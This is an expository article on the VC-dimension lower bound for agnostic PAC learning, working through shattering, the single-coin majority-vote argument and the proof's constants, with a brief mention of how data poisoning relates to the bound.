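# The VC lower bound for agnostic learning, and the cost of data poisoning measured against it

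## Excess error, VC dimension and worst-case guarantees

The VC lower bound for agnostic learning gives the accuracy that any learning algorithm must lose, in the worst case, when it learns from a limited number of examples. It depends on the number of examples, n, and the complexity of the class of prediction rules, d. This measure of complexity is called the VC dimension after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, who introduced it. If d = 10 and n = 1,000, then for any learner there is an honest (untampered) source of data on which its error exceeds that of the best rule in the class by about 0.017 on average, or 1.7 extra mistakes per hundred predictions. In general, this excess error is of order √(d/n). Here √(d/n) is 0.1, and multiplying it by a constant of about 0.17 gives 0.017. Kontorovich and Pinelis computed the constant in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct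 (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016).

### Error, best error and excess error

A labelled example is a pair (x, y), where x is the thing to classify and y, either 0 or 1, is its label. In an illustration that Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues use in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), x is a medical image and y = 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality. The data source is a probability distribution D over such pairs. It fixes how often each image turns up and, for each image, how likely each label is. The learner does not know D. It receives n independent examples from D, the training sample, and outputs a hypothesis, which is a function h that predicts a label for every possible x. The error of h is the probability that it mislabels a fresh example from the same source:

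L(h) = P(h(x) ≠ y).

A small error is not always achievable. If two patients with identical images can have different diagnoses, no function of the image gets both right. The learner's error is therefore compared with the best error achievable in a hypothesis class H, a set of functions that the designer fixes before seeing any data, such as all linear rules or all neural networks of one architecture. This best error, L*, is the smallest error of any hypothesis in H. The excess error of a learner is its expected error minus L*, where the expectation is over the random sample and any random choices the learner makes.

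Suppose the best linear rule mislabels 12 percent of images, and the learner outputs linear rules that mislabel 15 percent on average over samples of size n. Its excess error is 0.03. More data can shrink this excess, but it can't remove the other 0.12 as long as the learner uses only linear rules.

That remainder can have two causes. In the university course notes *Lecture 3*, Krishnamurthy (2017) distinguishes randomness in the labels from regularities that no member of H can express. A richer class can express more, so its best error is usually lower, but the learner has more candidates to tell apart, which tends to raise the excess error. The VC lower bound concerns only the excess error, not whether H was a sensible choice of class.

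In the realizable setting, some hypothesis in H has zero error, so L* = 0 and excess error is the same as error. The agnostic setting drops this assumption and allows D to be any distribution over labelled examples. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) treats L* as a measure of how noisy the problem is, with the realizable setting as the noiseless case. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy explain in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) that the optimal worst-case excess error is of order d/n when L* = 0 and of order √(d/n) when L* stays above a fixed positive constant. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, d/n is 0.01 and √(d/n) is 0.1, and the ratio between them grows with n.

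An improper learner may output a function outside H. On some distributions it can beat every hypothesis in H, which makes its excess error negative. Mathiasen and colleagues state the lower bound for improper and randomized learners too, so outputting a function outside H does not avoid it.

### Shattering and VC dimension

The VC dimension d measures how freely a class can assign labels. The number of hypotheses is a poor measure of how hard a class is to learn, because a modest sample is enough to learn a threshold on a line, though there are infinitely many.

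A class H shatters a set of m points if, for each of the 2^m ways of labelling those points with 0s and 1s, some hypothesis in H produces exactly that labelling. The VC dimension of H is the size of the largest set that H shatters. Proving that it equals d requires exhibiting one set of d points that H shatters and showing that H shatters no set of d + 1 points.

Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1. A threshold rule labels x with 1 if x < a and with 0 otherwise. Any single point c gets the label 1 from a threshold above c and the label 0 from a threshold below it, so the class shatters {c}. It shatters no set of two points c₁ < c₂, because labeling c₁ with 0 and c₂ with 1 would require both a ≤ c₁ and a > c₂.

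Intervals have VC dimension 2. An interval rule labels the points inside an interval 1 and all other points 0. Given two points, an interval can contain both, only the left, only the right, or neither, which gives all four labellings. No interval can label three points 1, 0, 1, because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one.

Halfspaces in the plane have VC dimension 3. Here a rule draws a straight line and labels one side 1 and the other side 0. Take the three corners of a triangle. A line can separate any one corner from the other two, or leave all three on the same side, and since either side may carry the label 1, this gives all eight labellings. (Three points on a common line would fail, but one good set of three is enough.)

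Any four points in the plane have a labeling that no halfspace can produce. Either one point lies in the triangle (possibly flattened) spanned by the other three, or the four points form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross. In the first case, the labeling assigns 1 to the three spanning points and 0 to the fourth. A halfspace that contains the three points contains their whole triangle, so it also contains the fourth. In the second case, the labeling assigns 1 to the ends of one diagonal and 0 to the ends of the other. The point where the diagonals cross would then have to lie on both sides of the halfspace's boundary line.

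The same argument in k dimensions gives k + 1, so the class in the opening example could be the linear rules on nine numerical features. VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters for many familiar classes, but not for all. The rules that label x by the sign of sin(θx) have a single parameter θ and infinite VC dimension, and for a class of infinite VC dimension no sample size gives a useful guarantee over all distributions. A finite class of M hypotheses has VC dimension at most log₂ M, since shattering d points requires 2^d different hypotheses.

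The lower bound uses shattered sets. On d shattered points, the likelier label at one point can be unrelated to the likelier label at another, so the learner must infer each of the d labels separately, with only n examples in total. Its error is compared with that of the best hypothesis in H, which predicts the likelier label at all d points, whatever those labels are.

### The order of choices

A statement that every learner has a bad data source depends on who chooses what, and when. First the learner is fixed as a complete procedure: for every possible sample of n examples, it is settled which hypothesis comes out, or with what probabilities. Next comes the distribution on which that particular procedure has the largest excess error. Only then does chance produce the sample. The minimax excess error is the best value that any learner can secure under this order:

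inf over learners A, sup over distributions D, of E[L(A(S))] − L*.

Here S is the random sample and A(S) is the hypothesis the learner outputs. The supremum ("sup") selects the worst distribution for a given learner, and the infimum ("inf") then selects the learner whose worst case is least bad.

The theorem shows that no single learner does well on every distribution. The distribution on which a given learner does badly may depend on both the learner and n. No distribution is unlearnable on its own, because for any fixed D, a learner that ignores its data and always outputs the best hypothesis for D has zero excess error.

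Kontorovich and Pinelis define their lower bound by taking the smallest minimax value over all hypothesis classes of VC dimension d. The bound therefore applies to every class of that dimension, so a designer cannot avoid it by choosing a different class with the same d.

### From excess error to sample size

Some authors state results like this one as the excess error for a given n, and others as the n required for a given excess error. The two forms are interchangeable, since setting √(d/n) = ε and solving for n gives n = d/ε².

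The constant in the error bound also carries over to the sample-size bound. Suppose every learner has a worst-case excess error of at least c√(d/n). A learner that guarantees at most ε must then satisfy c√(d/n) ≤ ε, so n ≥ c²d/ε². With c = 0.17 and VC dimension d = 10, guaranteeing an excess error of 0.01 takes at least about 2,900 examples, and guaranteeing 0.005 takes at least about 11,600. The minimum number of examples quadruples when ε is halved but only doubles when d is doubled.

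In the realizable setting, setting d/n = ε gives n = d/ε, so halving the error only doubles the data needed. Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, state that both this sample size and the agnostic d/ε² are tight up to constant factors. Ignoring constants, a learner with d = 10 and ε = 0.01 needs 1,000 examples in the realizable setting and 100,000 in the agnostic setting.

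Krishnamurthy gives both forms of the bound for a finite class of M hypotheses and empirical risk minimization, which picks a hypothesis with the fewest mistakes on the training sample. In one form, 2 ln(2M/δ)/ε² examples are enough to bring the excess error down to ε. In the other, n examples bring it down to √(2 ln(2M/δ)/n). With M = 1,000, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the second expression is about 0.15. This is an upper bound on the excess error of one learner, while the VC lower bound limits the guarantee possible for any learner.

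A bound in expectation limits the learner's average error over all the samples it might have received. A bound with confidence 1−δ applies to the one sample it did receive. Except with probability δ, the hypothesis learned from that sample has an error of at most L* + ε. This framework is called "probably approximately correct", or PAC, learning, where δ governs "probably" and ε governs "approximately". In the agnostic setting, such a guarantee requires a sample size of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε², which grows only logarithmically with 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 raises the natural logarithm of 1/δ from about 3.0 to 7.6, which has roughly the same effect on the sample size as raising the VC dimension by four or five.

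Lower bounds also come in both kinds, and converting one into the other can make the bound much weaker. Kontorovich and Pinelis restate an earlier theorem of the confidence kind: if n is at least 12.8d, then for every learner there is a distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, its hypothesis is worse than the best in the class by more than √(d/(320n)). For d = 10 and n = 1,000, that threshold is about 0.0056. Multiplying it by 1/64 gives a valid lower bound on the average of about 0.00009, nearly two hundred times smaller than 0.017. The weakness comes from the proof technique. By starting from their sharper bound in expectation, Kontorovich and Pinelis raised the probability from 1/64 to 0.238 at the same threshold, so an excess error of that size is fairly common on the hard distributions.

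### Where the bound came from

Arunachalam and de Wolf credit the agnostic lower bound to Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1974) and also cite Simon (1996). The original proof predates both the PAC model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in its realizable form in 1984, and the agnostic model, which followed in the work of Haussler (1992) and of Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994). Talagrand (1994) supplied the matching upper bound, which shows that empirical risk minimization achieves order √(d/n). The case between the realizable and fully agnostic settings, where L* is small but not zero, remained open until August 2026, when Mathiasen and colleagues gave a learner that matches the known lower bounds, up to a constant factor, at every value of L*.

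### Dishonest data

In data poisoning, an adversary replaces some of the training examples before the learner sees them, to make it err. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an adversary who targets one prediction, such as a business that plants fake likes and comments so that a social network shows its content to chosen users. Part of a learner's error under such an attack would have occurred even on honest data, and the VC lower bound gives the size of that part in the worst case.

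## Guessing one uncertain label from honest data

In the smallest case of the bound, the VC dimension is 1 and every example has the same point x, so only the label varies. The class H shatters {x}, which means it contains a hypothesis for each label. In the medical illustration, n patients have identical images but only some have the abnormality, and the learner must predict the diagnosis of the next patient with that image. Chornomaz and colleagues treat this as guessing a coin toss from n earlier tosses. Their lower bound for poisoned data starts from the same problem but adds an adversary who tampers with the tosses.

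Let the coin have margin ρ, a number between 0 and 1. A "positive" coin shows 1 with probability (1+ρ)/2, and a "negative" coin shows 0 with that probability. At ρ = 0.2 the split is 60 to 40. The best hypothesis in H predicts the likelier label and errs with probability (1−ρ)/2, so this is L*. A hypothesis that predicts the other label errs with probability (1+ρ)/2, which is ρ more. No other point ever occurs, so the learner's output matters only through its prediction at x, and an improper learner has nothing to gain. The excess error is therefore

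ρ × P(the learner picks the less likely label).

### Why majority vote is the best rule

Suppose the learner knows ρ and knows that the coin is one of the two just described. A lower bound that holds with this help also holds without it.

Any learner has two error probabilities, one under each coin, and the larger is at least their average. The average is a sum with one term per possible sample, so it can be minimized one sample at a time. If the learner picks one coin on a sample S, the term for S is half the probability that the other coin produces S. The average is therefore smallest when the learner always picks the coin under which S is more probable. Randomizing between the two predictions doesn't help, because it gives a weighted average of the two possible terms, which is at least as large as the smaller one.

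If S contains k ones and n−k zeros, the positive coin produces it with probability ((1+ρ)/2)^k · ((1−ρ)/2)^(n−k), and the negative coin swaps the exponents. The ratio of the two is

((1+ρ)/(1−ρ))^(2k−n),

which exceeds 1 exactly when the ones outnumber the zeros. With ρ = 0.2, for instance, the positive coin produces the sequence 1, 1, 0 with probability 0.144 and the negative coin with probability 0.096. So the best rule is to predict the majority label. It doesn't involve ρ, which means that knowing ρ was no help after all.

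Majority vote also has the same error rate under both coins, since exchanging 0s and 1s turns one coin into the other. Its worse error rate therefore equals its average over the two coins. Every other learner's average is at least as large as majority vote's, and its worse error rate is at least as large as its own average. Kontorovich and Pinelis use majority vote's equal error rates to prove that it is minimax.

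Ties need a rule when n is even. Kontorovich and Pinelis break them in favour of the first label in the sample, and they find that an even number of flips then gives exactly as accurate a guess as one flip fewer. For example, two patients give no better a guess than one. After an odd number of flips, one label leads by at least one, so another flip can produce a tie but can't reverse the lead.

For odd n, majority vote is wrong when more than half of the n flips show the less likely label. Each flip does so independently with probability (1−ρ)/2, so the number of flips showing that label is binomial. At ρ = 0.2, the probability of error is 0.4 after one flip, 0.352 after three, and still about 0.154 after 25.

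### A formula for the chance of error

Binomial sums are awkward to handle in proofs, so textbooks replace them with a simpler lower bound. If ρ² ≤ 1/2, meaning ρ is at most about 0.71, every learner errs on at least one of the two coins with probability at least

½(1 − √(1 − exp(−2nρ²))).

The usual derivation compares the binomial distribution with a normal one, using an inequality that Slud proved in 1977. A shorter derivation uses the overlap between the two coins' distributions over samples. It follows the general argument for testing two hypotheses in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* (Rogers, 2018), but keeps one quantity exact where Rogers rounds it.

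Write P₊(S) and P₋(S) for the probabilities with which the positive and the negative coin produce S. Let a be the sum, over all samples, of the smaller of the two, and let b be the sum of the larger. The error probability of majority vote, e, is a/2, by the argument above. Since the smaller and the larger of two numbers add up to the same total as the numbers themselves, a + b = 2, and so b = 2 − 2e. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

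a·b ≥ (Σ √(P₊(S)·P₋(S)))².

The sum on the right factors into one term per flip. Each flip has two outcomes, and each outcome contributes √((1+ρ)/2 · (1−ρ)/2), so the term is √(1−ρ²). For n flips the squared sum is (1−ρ²)^n. Substituting a = 2e and b = 2 − 2e yields

4e(1−e) ≥ (1−ρ²)^n, and hence e ≥ ½(1 − √(1 − (1−ρ²)^n)).

This version needs no condition on ρ and covers ties without special treatment. The textbook formula follows from it when ρ² ≤ 1/2, because 1 − u ≥ exp(−2u) for u between 0 and 1/2. The textbook formula needs some such condition because at ρ = 1 the coin always shows the same label and majority vote never errs, yet the formula is still positive.

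For n = 100 and ρ = 0.075, the error probability is about 0.227. The textbook formula gives a lower bound of 0.089, and the version with (1−ρ²)^n gives 0.172. The textbook bound is less than half the actual value, which weakens the constant in the final bound but not its dependence on n.

### The worst margin

With 100 flips and a margin of 0.075, the positive coin shows 53.75 ones on average and the negative coin 46.25. The count has a standard deviation of about 5 for either coin. The halfway mark, 50, is therefore three quarters of a standard deviation from each mean, and the count often lands on the wrong side of it.

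A larger margin moves the two means apart, which makes a wrong guess less likely, but it also increases the loss from a wrong guess, which equals the margin. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, explains that the coin in the agnostic lower bound must have label probabilities close enough to 1/2 that identifying them takes many samples, but far enough from 1/2 that mistakes matter.

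The normal approximation makes the compromise exact. Score each flip +1 if it shows the likelier label and −1 if it doesn't. The total has mean ρn and standard deviation √(n(1−ρ²)), which is close to √n when ρ is small. Majority vote errs when the total is negative, so its chance of error is about P(Z > ρ√n), where Z is a standard normal variable. The excess error is about

ρ · P(Z > ρ√n).

For n = 100 this gives the following values.

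| Margin ρ | Chance of picking the wrong label | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46% | 0.0046 |
| 0.05 | 31% | 0.0154 |
| 0.075 | 23% | 0.0170 |
| 0.10 | 16% | 0.0159 |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | 0.0046 |

A margin of 0.01 is almost undetectable in 100 flips, so the learner does little better than chance, but each wrong guess adds only 0.01 to the excess error. At a margin of 0.20, a wrong guess adds twenty times as much but happens about a twentieth as often. Between 0.05 and 0.10, the excess error stays within about 10% of its maximum, so the bound doesn't depend on choosing the margin precisely.

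To find the maximum for any n, put z = ρ√n. The excess error becomes

(1/√n) · z · P(Z > z),

and only the factor 1/√n depends on the sample size. The product z·P(Z > z) is largest where P(Z > z) = z·φ(z), φ being the normal density. At that point a one percent increase in the margin raises the cost of a mistake by one percent and lowers its probability by one percent. Kontorovich and Pinelis give the solution as z = 0.75179 and the maximum as 0.16997. The worst margin is therefore about 0.752/√n, and the excess error there is about 0.170/√n.

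At the worst margin, the chance of error is about 23 percent for every large n. Going from 100 flips to 10,000 doesn't lower it, because the worst margin shrinks from 0.075 to 0.0075. But a wrong guess adds less error when the margin is smaller, so the excess error falls from 0.017 to 0.0017. If the margin ρ is instead held at 0.075, a sample of 1,000 brings the chance of error below 1 percent.

The figure 0.170 is a limit for large n, but a slightly smaller constant works for every sample size. By Bernoulli's inequality (1−ρ²)^n is at least 1 − nρ², so the overlap bound gives e ≥ ½(1 − ρ√n). Choosing ρ = 1/(2√n) makes this 1/4, and the excess error is then at least

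1/(8√n) = 0.125/√n.

Kontorovich and Pinelis derive the same constant from properties of the binomial distribution. For a single flip, the excess error is exactly ρ(1−ρ)/2, which peaks at 0.125 when ρ = 1/2. For three flips, the worst margin is 0.366 and the excess error is 0.087, or 0.151/√3, where 0.151 is fairly close to the limiting constant. When the class shatters d points and the examples are spread evenly over them, each point gets about n/d flips, so 1/√n becomes √(d/n).

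### The price of confidence

With 100 flips and a margin of 0.075, the learner has no excess error in about 77 percent of samples and an excess error of 0.075 in the rest, for an average of 0.017. A guarantee with confidence 1−δ caps the probability of the bad outcome at δ, and the same pair of coins shows how many flips that requires.

Suppose a learner promises an excess error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. Give the coins a margin a hair above ε, so that picking the wrong label breaks the promise. If n is no larger than

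0.5·ln(1/(4δ))/ε²,

then exp(−2nε²) is at least 4δ. The textbook formula, evaluated at margin ε, is then at least ½(1 − √(1−4δ)). This exceeds δ, because the square of 1−2δ is 1 − 4δ + 4δ², slightly more than 1 − 4δ. The inequality is strict, which leaves room for the hair. On one of the two coins the learner fails too often, so it needs more flips than that. The argument applies for δ below 1/4 and ε below about 0.71.

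For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the textbook lower bound is about 644 flips, but the true requirement is higher. By the normal approximation, majority vote needs about 2,160 flips to reduce its error probability to 1 percent at a margin of 0.05. The overlap bound with (1−ρ²)^n gives about 1,290 flips, twice the textbook figure. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error probability of majority vote by exp(−nρ²/2), so 2·ln(1/δ)/ε² flips, here about 3,700, are enough. The lower and upper bounds both grow as log(1/δ)/ε² and differ by a constant factor when δ is small.

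Rogers's general theorem explains the ε² in the denominator. It guarantees that, for any two distributions P₀ and P₁, every test based on n examples has an error probability of at least ¼·exp(−n·KL) under one of them. Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one example drawn from P₀ raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio in favour of P₀. For the two coins it equals ρ·ln((1+ρ)/(1−ρ)), which is close to 2ρ² when ρ is small. One flip therefore supplies evidence of order ρ², and the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² flips to tell the coins apart reliably.

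Rogers converts the theorem into a sample size of at least ln(1/(8δ))/KL, or about 505 flips in the example. The 8 is larger than necessary because Rogers bounds the larger error probability by the sum of the two, and hence by 2δ. A test that keeps both below δ also keeps the larger below δ, so 4 can replace 8. The same theorem then gives about 643 flips, practically the textbook figure.

This argument doesn't use VC dimension, and the log(1/δ)/ε² term applies even to a class of two hypotheses that disagree at one point. Devroye and Lugosi (1995), in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning*, prove a bound of this form and another of order d/ε², and remark that because δ is typically small, the VC dimension doesn't influence the main term. That seems too strong for the values of δ in common use. Ignoring constants, ln(1/δ) exceeds d = 10 only when δ is below about 1 in 22,000, and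 for a class whose VC dimension is in the thousands, no realistic δ would make the confidence term dominate.

### A label without noise

If ρ = 1, the coin shows the same label every time, so the learner has zero excess error after one example, for every ε and δ. The coin that requires 644 flips has a margin of only 0.05, so even the best hypothesis mislabels 47.5 percent of examples.

With a single point, the margin determines the best error. Devroye and Lugosi separate the two by adding a point whose label is certain. In the simplest version of their construction, the uncertain point x appears with probability w and the certain point with probability 1−w. A wrong guess at x raises the error by wρ above the best error, so an excess of ε requires a margin of ε/w. About nw of the examples fall on x, and they provide evidence of order nw·(ε/w)², or nε²/w. The learner therefore needs on the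 order of w·log(1/δ)/ε² examples. The best error L* is w(1−ρ)/2, which is about half of w when the margin is small, so the required sample size grows in proportion to L*.

Devroye and Lugosi prove that for ε < L* < 1/4 the required sample size is at least

(L*/(4ε²)) · ln(1/(4δ)).

At L* = 0.1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this is about 32 examples. As L* falls towards ε, the expression approaches ln(1/(4δ))/(4ε), which grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

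The 1/ε rate still holds when the labels have no noise, provided the class shatters at least two points, but for a different reason. In Sutherland's lower bound for the realizable setting, one point carries most of the probability and the other d−1 points share the small remainder. A sample of moderate size is fairly likely to miss at least half of those rare points, and the learner can only guess their labels. With noisy labels, the learner can be wrong even about a point it has seen a hundred times.

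## The proof for a class of VC dimension d, and its constants

A class of VC dimension d shatters some set of d points, so a data source can put a separate coin at each of them. The standard textbook proof of the VC lower bound combines this arrangement with the single-coin calculation. It shows that for every class of VC dimension d, every learner and every n of at least d/4, there is a distribution on which the learner's excess error is at least

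√(d/(128n)), or about 0.088·√(d/n).

For d = 10 and n = 1,000 this is 0.0088, about half the 0.017 in the opening example. Kontorovich and Pinelis get the higher figure with the same kind of distributions by replacing the proof's estimates with exact values.

### A coin at each shattered point

Let x₁, …, x_d be points that H shatters, and let b be a sign pattern that assigns a plus or a minus to each of them. We draw an example from the distribution D_b by picking one of the d points uniformly at random and then tossing a coin for its label. We toss the positive coin if the point has a plus and the negative coin if it has a minus. All the coins have the same margin ρ. The family contains 2^d distributions, one for each sign pattern.

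With d = 10, the medical version has ten images that appear equally often. About 100 of 1,000 patients share each image, and for each image one diagnosis is slightly more common than the other.

Since H shatters the points, it contains a hypothesis that predicts the likelier label at every one of them. That hypothesis has error (1−ρ)/2. A function that predicts the less likely label at some point errs there with probability ρ more, and the point has weight 1/d. For any function, therefore,

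excess error = ρ × (share of the d points at which it predicts the less likely label).

With ρ = 0.035, for instance, a function that is wrong about three of the ten images has an excess error of 0.0105. The share of images a function gets wrong can't be negative, so a learner gains nothing on these distributions by outputting a function outside H.

The formula fails if H doesn't shatter the points. For example, thresholds on a line that predict 1 to the left of a cutoff and 0 to the right have VC dimension 1. If ten points on the line have likelier labels that alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on from left to right, the best threshold gets only five right. A learner that ignores the data and predicts 0 everywhere also gets five right, so its excess error is zero.

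The argument still fails if it uses only the patterns that thresholds can produce. Eleven patterns remain, each with all its 1s to the left of all its 0s. A learner that finds 1 to be the more likely label at the fifth point can then infer that 1 is also more likely at the first four, so it no longer has to make ten separate guesses.

### From the worst pattern to the average

The proof must show that every learner has a bad distribution, which may depend on the learner. It does so by averaging over the 2^d patterns. Any learner's largest excess error over the patterns is at least its average, so if a lower bound on the average holds for all learners, each learner has a pattern on which its excess error is at least that bound.

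The proof averages over all patterns because no single pattern is bad for every learner. For example, a learner that always predicts 1 has an excess error of zero on the all-plus pattern, ρ on the all-minus pattern, and ρ/2 on average over all patterns. Averaging proves that a bad pattern exists for each learner without identifying it. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, uses the same step in a proof without label noise and calls it the probabilistic method.

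Averaging over all patterns is equivalent to choosing the d signs by independent tosses of a fair coin. The tosses are used only in the proof. Each data source has fixed signs, which are the same for every example.

### Why the other points don't help

With random signs, the average excess error is ρ times the learner's probability of predicting the less likely label, averaged over the d points. The proof bounds this probability at each point separately.

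Suppose that k of the n examples fall on x₁. The labels at the other points depend only on the other signs, which are independent of the sign at x₁, so even a learner that knew all the other signs would have to guess the sign at x₁ from k flips of its coin. Majority vote is the best rule for this. The same holds at every point, so the learner with the smallest average excess error takes a separate majority vote at each. At a point that no example falls on, every prediction is wrong with probability 1/2.

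This step needs signs that are independent and fair. If all d signs were equal, a learner could pool the whole sample into one vote. For d = 10 and n = 1,000, it would have 1,000 flips of one coin instead of about 100 flips of each of ten, and the worst excess error would fall from 0.017 to 0.0054. If the signs were independent but each were plus with probability 0.9, a learner that always predicts 1 would be wrong at one point in ten on average. At a margin of 0.075, its average excess error would be 0.0075.

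Randomizing only one sign also gives too weak a bound. The learner then knows the other nine labels, and a mistake at the remaining point affects only a tenth of the examples, so the bound falls to about 0.0017. Moving all the weight to that point raises the bound to 0.0054, the single-coin value, but it then no longer depends on d. The course notes *Lecture-29* identify this as the weakness of Le Cam's two-point method, which compares only two distributions. A bound that grows with the dimension has to randomize all d coordinates.

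### How many labels each point gets

The number of examples that fall on a given point, k, is binomial with mean n/d. In the running example the mean is 100 and the standard deviation about 9.5. The textbook formula for a single coin bounds the error probability of majority vote from below by ½(1 − √(1 − exp(−2kρ²))). Since 1 − exp(−u) is at most u, this is at least

½(1 − ρ√(2k)).

The proof now has to average over the random k. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a concave function is at most the function of the average, and the square root is concave, so the average of √k is at most √(n/d). If a point received 50 examples in half of all samples and 150 in the other half, for instance, the average of √k would be 9.66, compared with √100 = 10. Uneven counts therefore only help the lower bound. Substituting √(n/d) for the average of √k gives

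average excess error ≥ (ρ/2)·(1 − √(2ρ²n/d)).

The right-hand side is largest at ρ = √(d/(8n)), where the square root in it equals 1/2 and the bound is ρ/4 = √(d/(128n)), as the theorem states. The single-coin formula requires ρ² ≤ 1/2, so n must be at least d/4.

For d = 10 and n = 1,000, the chosen margin is 0.035, so the likelier label at each image has a probability of about 51.8 percent. By the normal approximation, majority vote has an excess error of about 0.0128 at this margin, but the proof guarantees only 0.0088. The estimate for a single coin therefore accounts for about half of the gap between 0.0088 and 0.017, and the choice of margin accounts for the other half. The textbook expression is negative at the worst margin, about 0.075, so the proof has to use a smaller margin.

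The overlap bound for a single coin does better with no extra work. It puts the error probability after k flips at ½(1 − ρ√k) or more. The same steps then give (ρ/2)(1 − ρ√(n/d)), and the margin ½√(d/n) yields

excess error ≥ 0.125·√(d/n),

or 0.0125 in the example. Kontorovich and Pinelis prove this bound in the same way and extend it to all n/d above 3/41. They credit Audibert (2009) with an earlier proof by different methods.

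The hard distributions change with the sample size n because the margin shrinks as n grows. Chornomaz and colleagues instead prove their lower bound for poisoned data with a single distribution that is hard at infinitely many sample sizes.

### Equal weights and noisy labels

The choice of equal weights affects the constant more than the rate. A point with weight p gets about pn examples. If each point has its own worst margin, it contributes about p × 0.17/√(pn), or 0.17·√(p/n), to the excess error. The sum over d points is largest when all the weights are 1/d. Putting half the weight on one of ten points and spreading the rest evenly over the other nine lowers the total by about 11 percent. But if nearly all the weight is on one point, the problem is close to the single-coin problem and the factor √d disappears.

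To control the best error, Devroye and Lugosi again include a point whose label is certain, and they spread the uncertain labels over d−1 lightly weighted points. For large n, the excess error is then at least

√(L*(d−1)/(8n)) · (1 − 2/n)^(2n).

The second factor is close to 0.018. At L* = 0.25, d = 10 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 0.0003, more than fifty times smaller than 0.017. The bound is useful for showing the dependence on L*.

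The labels also have to be noisy once the sample is large. In Sutherland's noise-free version, the class shatters 2n points and the learner sees n examples. At least half the points are missing from the sample, and the learner is wrong half the time on those, so its expected error is at least 1/4. The argument gives no useful bound for ten points and 1,000 examples, because the sample almost certainly contains every point and one observation is enough to learn a noise-free label.

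For n up to d/2, a simplified bound by Kontorovich and Pinelis is largest at margin ρ = 1, which means no noise. The bound is then ½(1 − n/d), which equals Sutherland's 1/4 at n = d/2.

### Assouad's lemma and a proof by Fano's method

The proof is an instance of Assouad's lemma, a general tool for lower bounds in statistics, and Devroye and Lugosi credit the method of their proof to Assouad. *Lecture-29* states the lemma for a family of distributions, one for each string of d bits, where every bit the learner gets wrong adds at least a fixed amount to the loss. If samples from any two distributions whose strings differ in one bit are hard to tell apart, the expected loss is at least a constant times d times that amount.

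Here a wrong bit costs ρ/d, and the lemma gives

(ρ/4)·(1 − TV).

TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions over samples, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. A short calculation shows that TV is at most √(2ρ²n/d), so the lemma yields half of the textbook expression. The lemma loses a factor of two because it also covers estimators whose output isn't one of the strings, and its proof has to round that output to the nearest string. The direct proof doesn't need this rounding because a learner's predictions at the d points already form a string.

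In *Lecture 16*, Kandasamy, Guan and Xiong (2023) obtain the same rate from a smaller family. They keep about 2^(d/8) patterns, any two of which differ in at least d/8 places, and apply Fano's inequality, which limits how reliably a learner can identify one of many distributions. Identifying the pattern takes information of order d, and each example supplies information of order ρ². The learner therefore fails when nρ² is small compared with d, which again makes the critical margin of order √(d/n). Their theorem assumes d ≥ 8 and leaves the constant unspecified, whereas the proof with independent signs holds for all d ≥ 1 and gives an explicit constant.

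### The textbook's sample size

The textbook also converts its bound into the sample size needed for a guarantee that holds with a given confidence. It sets the margin to ρ = 8ε. If n is less than d/(8ρ²), the average excess error is at least ρ/4, which is 2ε. The excess error is at most ρ, its value when the classifier is wrong at every point. If the excess error exceeds ε with probability q, its mean is at most ε + 8εq. The mean is at least 2ε, so q is at least 1/8.

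Substituting ρ = 8ε into d/(8ρ²) gives

n < d/(512ε²).

A learner that keeps its excess error below ε with probability greater than 7/8 therefore needs at least d/(512ε²) examples. The heading of the textbook's section instead gives 8d/ε², which is 4,096 times as many. The mistake comes from multiplying d/(8ε²) by 64 in the substitution instead of dividing by 64. Kontorovich and Pinelis point this out and give 512 as the constant that the proof supports. van Erven (2021), in *Errata Relevant to Machine Learning Theory Course for "Understanding Machine Learning"*, corrects other points in the same chapter but not this one.

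For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the proof gives a lower bound of 195 examples, while the heading states 800,000. The larger figure is unproved, and it does not hold for every class. On the class of all labellings of d points, Kontorovich and Pinelis show that a suitable learner has a worst-case expected excess error of about 0.17·√(d/n). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the excess error exceeds ε is at most its mean divided by ε. This bound falls to 1/8 once n reaches about 1.85·d/ε², or about 185,000 examples here.

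The correction leaves the rate d/ε² unchanged, and the textbook's theorem still holds because it asserts only that some constant exists. But the correction does change how many examples the proof shows are needed. At ε = 0.05 and d = 10, the corrected bound requires only eight examples, while the single-coin argument already required 644 at δ = 0.01. A learner has to meet both requirements, and with these constants the bound involving the VC dimension is larger only when d exceeds about 820.

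### Where 320 and 1/64 come from

Anthony and Bartlett (1999) proved the confidence bound with threshold √(d/(320n)) and probability 1/64. The course chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* reproduces their proof, which uses the same family of distributions and the same averaging over signs.

The proof's single-coin estimate is half the textbook's because it counts the mistakes of majority vote under only one of the two coins. The proof chooses the margin so that the learner is wrong, on average, about at least 1/8 of the points. The share of wrong points then exceeds 7/8 × 1/8 = 7/64 with probability at least 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. An excess error of ε therefore corresponds to a margin of 64ε/7. With that margin, the condition on the sample size reduces to n/d ≤ 0.003127/ε², provided ε is at most 1/64. The reciprocal of 0.003127 is 319.8, which rounds up to 320.

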